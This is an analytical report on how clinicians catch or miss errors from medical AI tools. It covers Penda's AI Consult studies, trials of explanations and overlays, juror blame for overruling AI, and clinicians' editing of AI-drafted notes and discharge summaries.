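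- **Green** means that it found no concerns, and a tick appears.
- **Yellow** means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open the message.
- **Red** means a serious safety concern. A message interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to follow it.

Penda ran the check after each field, which gives clinicians the advice while the decision is still easy to change. It had considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Some clinicians, however, wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda had to coach them to write during the visit.

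The team also had to limit interruptions. Early versions produced too many red alerts about missing details of the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for them. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert could trigger a new check on an unfinished note, which produced another red alert. Penda added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether a warning was coming. The tick saves them time, but it also means they now see an explicit all-clear where they previously saw nothing.

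### The 2025 study

Penda gave the new version to about half of its clinicians from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the others, it ran in "shadow mode", recording what it would have shown but displaying nothing. The study's abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, though the two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in a random sample of 5,666 visit records.

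In the main period, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than clinicians without it. In absolute terms, the published figures imply that reviewers found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it. The reviewers often disagreed with each other about what counted as an error.

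The reduction came with a change in how clinicians responded to red alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last check on at least one part of the visit still gave a red signal. At first, the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts made little difference. It later fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't.

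Penda attributes much of this to what it calls active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and managers told clinicians their own left-in-red rates and how they ranked against their peers. In February, before active deployment began, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were only 6% and 4%, and either could have been due to chance. However, Penda was also making the software faster and adjusting its thresholds that month. Those changes, or clinicians' practice with the tool, may explain some of the later improvement, and the study can't separate their effects from those of the coaching.

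Clinicians in the AI group also began to trigger fewer red signals. The share of visits in which the first check on any part gave a red signal fell from 45% to 35%, but stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues think clinicians were learning from the feedback. Clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a red signal, since their notes became longer.

Using the left-in-red rate as a target rewards clinicians for agreeing with the AI. A clinician's rate goes up if she correctly rejects a false red alert and down if she gives in to it. If most red alerts are correct, pressure to clear them should still reduce errors overall, but it could also lead clinicians to catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

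The signals did contain useful information. The table shows how often the reviewing physicians found an error, broken down by the last signal for that part of the visit. It covers both groups, including signals the clinicians couldn't see.

| Last signal | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

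Treatment plans that ended with a green tick were therefore less likely to contain an error, but a third of them still did. For tests, the colour made no clear difference to the error rate.

Researchers could use shadow mode to test whether the tick makes clinicians less careful. They could compare the errors of clinicians who saw the tick with those of clinicians who didn't, using only visits in which the first signal was green. If the tick reassures clinicians too much, those who saw it should make more errors.

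Penda's safety reports included two deaths in which heeding the alerts might have helped. One was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the group that couldn't see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, for whom AI Consult issued several red alerts. This was early in the rollout, when red alerts didn't display reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

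Clinicians with the tool also spent longer on each visit, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 for those without it. Among patients who answered a follow-up call about a week later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, which is not a clear difference. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it, and several of its authors work for Penda.

### The 2026 randomised trial

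In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it. The trial ran at 16 Penda clinics from 22 April to 16 July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

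Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the AI group instead had 23% lower odds of failure. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

The adjustment could reverse the direction of the result because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment was more likely to fail at the clinics with more AI-group visits, with or without the tool, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was.

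Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe but did not reduce treatment failure, and that any benefit is probably modest. Their estimate of the effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its planned sample size assumed that the tool would halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a 16% fall, in line with the earlier fall in diagnostic errors, would require more than 80,000 patients under the same assumptions about clustering and statistical power. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms. In University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston says the results show that AI can fit safely into clinical work. The trial paper cautions that finding no difference in severe events doesn't establish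 that care is equally safe with and without the tool.

As in the 2025 study, independent physicians did rate the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly. Better decisions may have little effect on a two-week outcome if most patients with coughs and fevers recover anyway. Some of the improvement in ratings may also come from fuller notes rather than better care, since fuller notes may lead reviewers to judge the same treatment more favourably.

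The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918, unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42, and neutral in 40. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and didn't follow it in 232. This was a far stronger response than drug-safety alerts usually get, but the panel still thought clinicians' decisions to follow the advice or not were unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of those, clinicians had followed the advice fully or partly. Many evidently read the alert and then made only some of the changes that the panel thought the patient needed.

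Unlike the 2025 rollout, the trial added no incentives or enforcement to get clinicians to use the advice. It is therefore a better test than the rollout of simply switching the software on, but a weaker test of combining it with coaching. Clinicians in the comparison group may have learned some of the practices the tool encourages from colleagues or from using the on-request version in 2024, which would make the two groups more alike. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback. A clinic with weaker supervision might have more errors for the alerts to prevent, but fewer people to make sure clinicians acted on them.

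## Whether explanations, marks and records help clinicians reject wrong advice

When advice arrives in time but is wrong, the clinician has to recognise the error and be willing to act against the software. Designers try to help clinicians recognise errors by showing reasons for the AI's answer or marking the part of the image it concerns. Whether clinicians are willing to overrule the software depends more on the consequences of disagreeing, including whether the hospital records the disagreement and how a jury would judge it.

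### Explanations of image software

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known test of explanations in *JAMA* in December 2023. Hospital clinicians in 13 American states read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from systematically biased models, and some clinicians also saw an image-based explanation of each prediction.

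Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives these figures for their accuracy with the AI:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost to biased advice, and that gain could be due to chance. Without explanations, clinicians gained about three points from standard advice and lost almost four times as much from biased advice. At those rates, the AI would make clinicians worse overall if more than a fifth of its advice resembled the biased model's. With explanations, the threshold would be about a third, though part of that difference comes from the small, uncertain gain on biased advice.

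Two thirds of the clinicians didn't know that an AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics, so many may not have known what to look for. A more basic problem is that image explanations usually show where the software found its evidence, and the place can be right when the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose an AI attributes a cloudy area at the base of a lung to pneumonia, when it is actually fluid caused by heart failure. A heatmap, which colours the regions that influenced the result, will highlight the cloudy area. The doctor can then confirm that something is there, but the heatmap doesn't help her tell whether it is fluid or infection.

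Giving clinicians more information about a suggestion doesn't seem to help them reject wrong ones. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) gave 92 radiologists 15 mammograms and suggested a BI-RADS category for each breast. Eight of the 30 suggestions were wrong, six by one category and two by two categories. In one experiment, some radiologists saw only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and others could open the heatmap and a list of case attributes, such as the shape, margin and density of a suspicious area. Radiologists in all three groups tended to follow the suggestions, whether right or wrong.

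Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that extra information might not help because busy people may pick out the parts that support the decision they already favour. They also suggest that an elaborate explanation may make the software seem reliable, even to someone who hasn't examined it.

The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit because it and a companion experiment split the 92 radiologists into seven groups of about 13. A senior radiologist also drew the heatmaps by hand, so the heatmaps for wrong advice may have looked more sensible than a real model's would. And an error of one BI-RADS category is subtle enough that even a careful reader might not notice it.

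*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a study with a similar result, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with the areas behind the prediction highlighted as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the highlighting, though the second gain could be due to chance. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the highlighting changed the share of the AI's errors that the neurosurgeons caught.

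Much of the research on explanations doesn't measure whether they help clinicians reject wrong advice. The review singles out a carefully designed trial with 118 participants, in which counterfactual explanations did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. These explanations show how an image would have to differ for the AI to change its answer. The participants weren't experts, however, and a rise in trust is ambiguous evidence, because a clinician who trusts the AI more will probably accept more of its errors as well as more of its correct answers.

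### Explanations written by an LLM

An LLM can give reasons for a diagnosis in words, which gives the clinician more to check than a coloured patch but may also make a wrong diagnosis more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes an answer sound more certain than it should, but reports finding no study that tested this directly. The dermatology project by Xu and colleagues offers some evidence. Its lay participants judged whether moles were cancerous. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, every type of explanation improved their accuracy, largely because they deferred to the AI. LLM explanations were especially persuasive and raised people's confidence even when the model was wrong.

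The form of the explanation may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group worked alone. The other three saw output from GPT-4, a model now well out of date, in the form of either a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

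| | Plain answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% for the first on the list | 80% |
| Radiologists agreed with a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Radiologists agreed with a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Gain over radiologists working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was too large to put down to chance.

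Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but only the comparison with the list supports this. Radiologists agreed with wrong diagnoses about equally often whether they saw a page of reasoning or a plain answer with almost none. Those who saw the reasoning did better mainly because they accepted correct diagnoses more often. They also had one more correct diagnosis to accept, because GPT-4 was right in one more of the 20 cases when the researchers told it to reason step by step.

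When the step-by-step answer reached a correct diagnosis, radiologists agreed with it in 94% of cases with a faulty explanation and 91% of cases with a sound one. If they had used the reasoning to test the diagnosis, they should have agreed less often when the reasoning was faulty. They may have judged the diagnosis against the images and their own knowledge and paid less attention to the reasoning.

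The statistical checks on this point gave conflicting results. After allowing for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high when they saw step-by-step reasoning as when they saw a plain answer. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant benefit. Accuracy on those cases was 90% with the plain answer, 94% with the reasoning and 96% with the list. The researchers note that this check excludes the cases in which the model's help made the most difference.

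The list's failure is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, the correct one was further down. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop looking for others. They cite research showing that people are poor at noticing missing branches in fault trees, which are branching diagrams of possible causes. Length can't explain the difference between the lists and the step-by-step answers, since both ran to roughly 200 words.

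Some of the gap between the list and the other formats may come from the cases themselves. GPT-4 was wrong in seven cases when it made a list, five when it gave a plain answer and four when it reasoned step by step, so the radiologists did not face the same errors in each format. A wrong diagnosis that fits the images well is hard to reject in any format. The researchers also counted any match with GPT-4's diagnosis as agreement, even when the radiologist would have made the same mistake alone. Radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis may have replaced it with another wrong one, so counting only correct final diagnoses as catches would not raise the catch rate and would probably lower it.

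### Warnings and nudges

Hospitals could instead try to change clinicians' attitudes to AI before showing them its advice. In their companion experiment, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed radiologists a video about the promise of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both, while a fourth group saw no video. The videos had only a limited effect, and radiologists continued to follow wrong suggestions. The Pakistani trial with planted errors also suggests that preparation may not be enough, since its physicians followed wrong advice despite having spent 20 hours learning to use LLMs critically.

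Even a warning that helps clinicians catch more wrong outputs might not reduce the total number of errors. The hypothetical clinician reviewed 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. She caught 40% of the wrong ones and overrode 3% of the correct ones, which left 87 errors. Suppose a general warning makes her more suspicious of every output, so that she catches 55% of the wrong ones but overrides 6% of the correct ones. She then leaves 45 errors uncorrected and adds 54, for a total of 99.

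A cue that points to particular outputs could do better. Suppose a second system flags 200 of the 1,000 outputs as doubtful, including 70 of the 100 wrong ones. The clinician checks the flagged outputs closely, catching 70% of the wrong ones and overriding 6% of the correct ones. She checks the rest a little less closely than before, catching 30% of the wrong ones and overriding 2% of the correct ones. Total errors, counting both missed wrong outputs and overridden correct ones, fall to about 65. However, she now catches only nine of the 30 wrong outputs without a flag, instead of 12.

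Researchers have to include both right and wrong advice to tell these two kinds of cue apart. In the Pakistani group's later trial of a behavioural nudge, 72 physicians work with ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice contains errors in three of the six cases. If the nudge improves physicians' judgement, their scores should rise on those three cases without falling on the other three. If it only makes them suspicious, the gain will come with lower scores on the cases where the advice is sound.

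### Overlays that show a surgeon where to cut

Marks can also recommend an action. Some developers are working on software that adds marks to the surgeon's video during an operation, for instance to show where it is safe to cut when removing a gallbladder. A wrong cut can't be undone and may injure the bile duct.

STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) describes an experiment by Morais and colleagues, published in *Surgical Endoscopy*, in which 19 surgeons accepted or rejected overlays on 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations. The researchers made the overlays themselves, and no real AI was involved. Surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Overall, 65.4% of their decisions were right.

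The surgeons distinguished only slightly between correct and wrong overlays. The published percentages imply that they rejected 37 of about 160 correct overlays, along with 28 wrong ones, so more than half of their rejections were mistakes. A surgeon who accepted every overlay would have been right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than these surgeons were. The same was true of the radiologists in the knee MRI study.

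Surgeons should still not accept every overlay, because about three in ten of the marks were wrong and a wrongly accepted cut can do far more harm than a wrongly rejected one. In a real operation, the surgeon can move the tissue, change the camera angle or dissect a little further before deciding, which she can't do with a still frame. But she would also have more to attend to and less time to study the mark.

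*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (2026), a review of software for this operation, recommends that the display distinguish visible structures from those the software has only inferred, avoid language that seems to authorise a cut, and let surgeons hide the overlay to see clean video. The review also notes that an accurate warning may be useless if it appears after a dangerous movement has begun. These proposals are sensible and based on known biases, but Morais's results suggest that developers should test them with wrong overlays as well as correct ones.

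The review also recommends that surgeons be able to document disagreement with the AI. These records would help a hospital find the software's errors, but they could also be used as evidence against a surgeon who turned out to be wrong.

### Whether the AI's answer stays on file

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a record changes radiologists' decisions. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw an AI result of "Normal" or "Abnormal" on each image and heard the experimenter read it aloud.

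Bernstein and colleagues chose the AI's results themselves, including twelve wrong ones: four cancers labelled normal and eight healthy images labelled abnormal. In one session, the radiologists believed the AI's results would not be saved. In the other two, they believed the results would be saved, and in the last of these a box also marked the suspicious region whenever the AI called an image abnormal. The figures come from five radiologists because the researchers excluded a sixth who had seen through the cover story.

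| | Cancers missed when the AI wrongly said "Normal" | Needless scans ordered when the AI wrongly said "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The first row gives the radiologists' decisions on the same images before they saw any AI result. Wrong advice raised the share of the four cancers they missed from almost none to between a fifth and a third. Repeated practice on the same images should have made the later sessions easier, so the true effect may be larger.

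Bernstein and colleagues cite a similar result from older mammography software. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of readers who used it recognised the cancer, compared with 46% of readers who worked without it.

The effect of keeping the results is much less certain. Radiologists ordered needless scans more often when they thought the results would stay on file, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.03). They also missed more cancers, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). With five radiologists and eight images, the difference in needless scans comes to about two decisions out of 40. A permanent record might matter more in a clinic, because these radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient could sue them.

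The box appeared only on images the AI called abnormal, yet when boxes were shown, radiologists missed fewer of the cancers that the AI had called normal (*p* = 0.04). The opposite would be expected if marks simply drew attention away from unmarked images. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved effort on the marked images and left radiologists with more energy to search the others. But the session with boxes always came last, after the radiologists had read the same X-rays three times, so familiarity with the images could explain the improvement just as well. The box's apparent effect on needless scans could be chance.

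### How jurors assign blame

Bernstein and his colleagues then studied the legal risk directly, by asking members of the public to act as jurors. In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer and faced a lawsuit. The researchers varied what the jurors learned about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, give the results for the brain bleed:

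| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleed, with no mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About a third |
| The AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the story. Jurors judged the radiologist considerably more harshly when an AI had caught the bleed than when nobody had used AI. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour. It is less clear whether a radiologist gains any protection when the AI makes the same mistake. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, the two groups had 652 and 682 jurors, each divided among five versions. That leaves about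 130 jurors per version, too few to distinguish 50% from 56%.

Jurors were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates, including when the radiologist had disagreed with it. Bernstein thinks people often assume that AI gets everything right. Rejecting a flag looks reckless to someone who assumes this, but not to someone who knows that many flags are false alarms and that the radiologist correctly dismisses them every day.

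The order of work also affects blame. In a follow-up study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 people read about the brain bleed, which the AI had flagged and the radiologist had not accepted. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag; in the other, the radiologist read it both before and after. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice.

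Jurors therefore favor the AI-second workflow, even though the experiments on answer order found no consistent evidence that it helps clinicians catch more errors. A second look may seem more careful to them. A hospital could adopt the workflow for legal protection and gain little safety from it. Its radiologists would also have to read scans twice, and Bettelheim asks whether they have time to do so.

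These studies concern a radiologist who rejected good advice. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer* describes an experiment about treatment advice, with 2,000 American adults. An AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and a doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow an AI's recommendation of unusual treatment probably face less legal risk than many people assume.

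Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that had adopted the software. The researchers attribute this to a belief that the person using the technology controls it. The finding is some evidence for Elish's moral crumple zone, at least as a description of public opinion.

Mock jurors read a short summary and don't hear opposing experts or deliberate with one another, so their answers can't show how real trials would end. There are still few legal precedents on AI and malpractice, and most malpractice cases settle out of court. Jurors' views can matter even without a trial, because lawyers negotiate settlements with a possible verdict in mind and doctors respond to the risks they believe they face.

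### Which errors these incentives favour

When the AI flags something and the radiologist sees nothing, she can order another scan or reject the flag. An unnecessary scan means a needless test and some anxious days for the patient, but is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. If she rejects a correct flag, the record will show that she was warned. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the jury studies, says in Penn State's account that the cost of disagreeing with AI is "too high". These incentives favour errors of commission, in which radiologists accept the AI's false alarms. Bernstein calls the likely result defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves.

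The incentives are more mixed when the AI calls an image normal but the radiologist suspects something. She has good reason to act on her suspicion because she can order a scan at little legal risk. The AI's result may weaken that reason slightly if jurors are kinder to someone who made the same mistake as the software. If neither she nor the AI has noticed the bleed, the threat of blame could make her search harder, but it can't make her reject advice that looks right to her.

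The jury figures allow a rough estimate of these effects. Suppose that without AI, a radiologist gives a missed bleed 60 times the weight of a needless scan, counting everything that matters to her. She should order a scan whenever she thinks the chance of a bleed is above one in 61, or about 1.6%. If the weight she gives a miss changes in proportion to the share of jurors who side with the patient, a rejected AI flag raises the ratio to 78 and lowers her threshold to about 1.3%. A "normal" result from the AI lowers the ratio to about 54 and raises her threshold to about 1.8%.

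Those changes are modest, much smaller than the effect a good AI's flag should have on a doctor's estimate of the risk. But they may be underestimates. A flag on file could also make a patient more likely to sue, which the jury studies didn't measure, and a doctor may fear a lawsuit far more than the odds justify.

Bernstein's X-ray experiment doesn't settle whether records mainly encourage false alarms. The difference between keeping and deleting results was about six percentage points for both kinds of error. The difference was statistically clearer for needless scans partly because the experiment included twice as many false alarms as missed cancers.

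Pressure to agree with flags isn't always harmful, because clinicians reject some correct flags. If the arbiters in the London screening study had accepted every flag out of fear, they might have found some cancers earlier, but they would also have recalled about 25 more healthy women for each of those cancers. Fear of blame makes clinicians more willing to act on any flag, but it doesn't help them tell correct flags from false ones.

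The American Medical Association wants to change who pays when clinical AI harms patients. Its framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets indemnification clauses, which make one side of a contract cover the other's legal costs (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Bettelheim adds that in November 2026 the association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability in such cases. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance.

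The effect of legal protection on errors would depend on which doctors it covered. A law that protected only doctors who had followed the AI would make following it even safer relative to overruling it. To encourage clinicians to reject wrong advice, the law would also have to protect doctors who had a reasonable basis for overruling the AI but turned out to be mistaken. Protection that was too broad could give doctors less reason to check the advice. Publishing the AI's error rates has fewer drawbacks, since it could temper jurors' faith in the AI and help clinicians judge when to doubt it.

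Deleting the AI's results would prevent anyone from holding a disagreement against a clinician, but it would also destroy the evidence needed to measure the catch rate and to notice that the software keeps failing on a particular group of patients. A hospital could instead store the results outside the patient's file, in a separate database for quality monitoring. Clinicians would feel free to disagree with the AI only if they trusted that the database would stay out of court, and whether it did would depend on local law.

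## Which errors clinicians catch when they edit AI-drafted documents

Hospitals and clinics now use LLMs to draft visit notes from recorded consultations, summaries of hospital stays and replies to patients' messages, and they rely on a clinician to correct each draft before signing or sending it. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted discharge letter accepts every sentence in it, including any she only skimmed, whereas a radiologist who rejects an AI's flag is judging a single claim.

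### Comparing a draft with its source

If a visit note contains 40 statements, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, about one note in three will contain at least one error. If the doctor spends five seconds checking each statement against the patient's record, a transcript or her memory of the visit, checking the note takes more than three minutes, which could use up most of the time the draft saves her.

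To find omissions as well, the clinician has to start from the source and check whether its details appear in the draft. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology for clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's output is hardly practical with drafted documents. A doctor can write down a diagnosis first, but to work out a complete letter first, she would have to write it herself.

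### Three kinds of draft error

| Kind of error | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | The note of a telephone call describes a physical examination | Nothing in the source corresponds to the statement |
| Plausible substitution | A doctor types "MS" for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and the draft has "multiple sclerosis" | The source has something in the same place, but with a different meaning |
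| Missing content | The patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the note leaves it out | Only a reader who remembers the allergy or looks for it will notice |

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Two of them added physical examinations to notes of telephone consultations, recording what the patient had described as if the clinician had observed it. In one consultation, the clinician said aloud that they would normally examine the patient but couldn't. The note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash.

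Some word substitutions are so absurd that a reader would notice them. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic whose AI scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for plant care, and nebivolol, a heart drug, into "patient reports no fun". The clinic also found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment. A tired cardiologist could more easily miss that line because it reads like ordinary medical advice.

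*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) examined 100 emergency summaries by GPT-4, a model now well out of date. Of these, 42% contained invented information, 47% left out something clinically relevant and 10% reported something inaccurately. Inventions and inaccuracies were most common in the plan for the patient's care, while omissions were most common in the history and examination findings. Most of the errors had little potential for harm.

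### The paediatric discharge trial

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial, posted on medRxiv in October 2026, in which researchers counted how many errors of two kinds doctors corrected. The researchers, at a paediatric emergency department, randomly assigned 153 children's discharges to the usual template or to a draft from an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 of these, 58 with AI drafts.

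Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but corrected only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%).

A doctor may notice an invented sentence because she doesn't recognise it. A wrongly expanded abbreviation may be harder to notice, because it appears where she expects to find something and matches letters that someone typed. If she checks only whether the draft covers the right points in the right order, she will miss it.

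Both rates are imprecise because there were so few errors. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 62% to 93% for the additions and from 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. These intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference if the errors were independent, but they may not have been. If the model misread the same abbreviation in ten drafts, or one hurried doctor signed many of them, the 22 expansions would amount to fewer than 22 independent tests. Random assignment doesn't help with this comparison, because both rates come from the AI group.

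Together, the clinicians caught 24 of 44 errors (55%), but that figure depends partly on the mix of errors. At the same two catch rates, they would have caught 68% overall if 33 of the 44 had been additions, and 41% if 33 had been abbreviation errors. A software update that changed the mix could therefore change a hospital's overall catch rate even if its doctors reviewed drafts exactly as before. The software could also make the harder errors easier to check, for instance by showing the original abbreviation beside each expansion.

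No discrepancy in the final physician-facing records of the 117 children was rated seriously consequential. This is reassuring about the errors that got through, but only 58 of the records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of serious errors in such records could still be as high as about 5%. Families understood the discharge information about equally well in both groups.

### Errors planted in replies to patients

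Doctors did worse in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area answered 18 patient messages using AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and the researchers checked whether the physicians removed them before "sending" the replies.

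According to the clinical information service epocrates, 13 to 15 participants failed to deal with the errors adequately. If that range applies to each of the four errors, the average physician missed 2.6 to 3 of them and caught 25% to 35%. Some of the physicians who missed errors sent the draft unedited, while others changed the wording but left the error in.

The researchers knew where every error was, so they could count misses directly. But four errors are a small sample of what can go wrong in a reply. Even with more physicians, the results would depend on those four, and a different four might have been much easier or harder to spot.

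*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, which seems to contradict the idea that missing content is harder to notice. One possible explanation is that medical knowledge alone is enough to notice some omissions, such as a reply to a patient with chest pain that doesn't mention emergency care. Noticing that a visit note leaves out a penicillin allergy also takes information about the patient. It's also possible that the physicians were reading too quickly for the kind of error to make much difference.

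Outside simulations, clinicians often avoid errors in AI drafts by not using the drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used AI-drafted replies 19.4% of the time. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave them more to read. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study in which physicians had to do more editing because drafts contained errors and unnecessary detail. If drafts take too long to correct, doctors may go back to writing their own replies or correct less.

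### When editing improves a draft

Editing can also make a draft worse. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 cases and, after an hour's break, edited AI drafts for the same cases. The model was small, but the researchers had trained it on 592 of the hospital's own cases. Three other physicians rated all the notes without knowing how each had been produced.

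Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, made a similar comparison with 17 physicians at an eye department in Kyoto. Eight edited AI drafts and nine wrote documents from scratch, all for the same six simulated patients.

| Average rating | Written without AI | Unedited AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, completeness (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
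| Seoul, correctness (1–5) | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Seoul, conciseness (1–5) | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Seoul, clinical utility (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |
| Kyoto, discharge summaries overall (0–10) | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Kyoto, referral letters overall (0–10) | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

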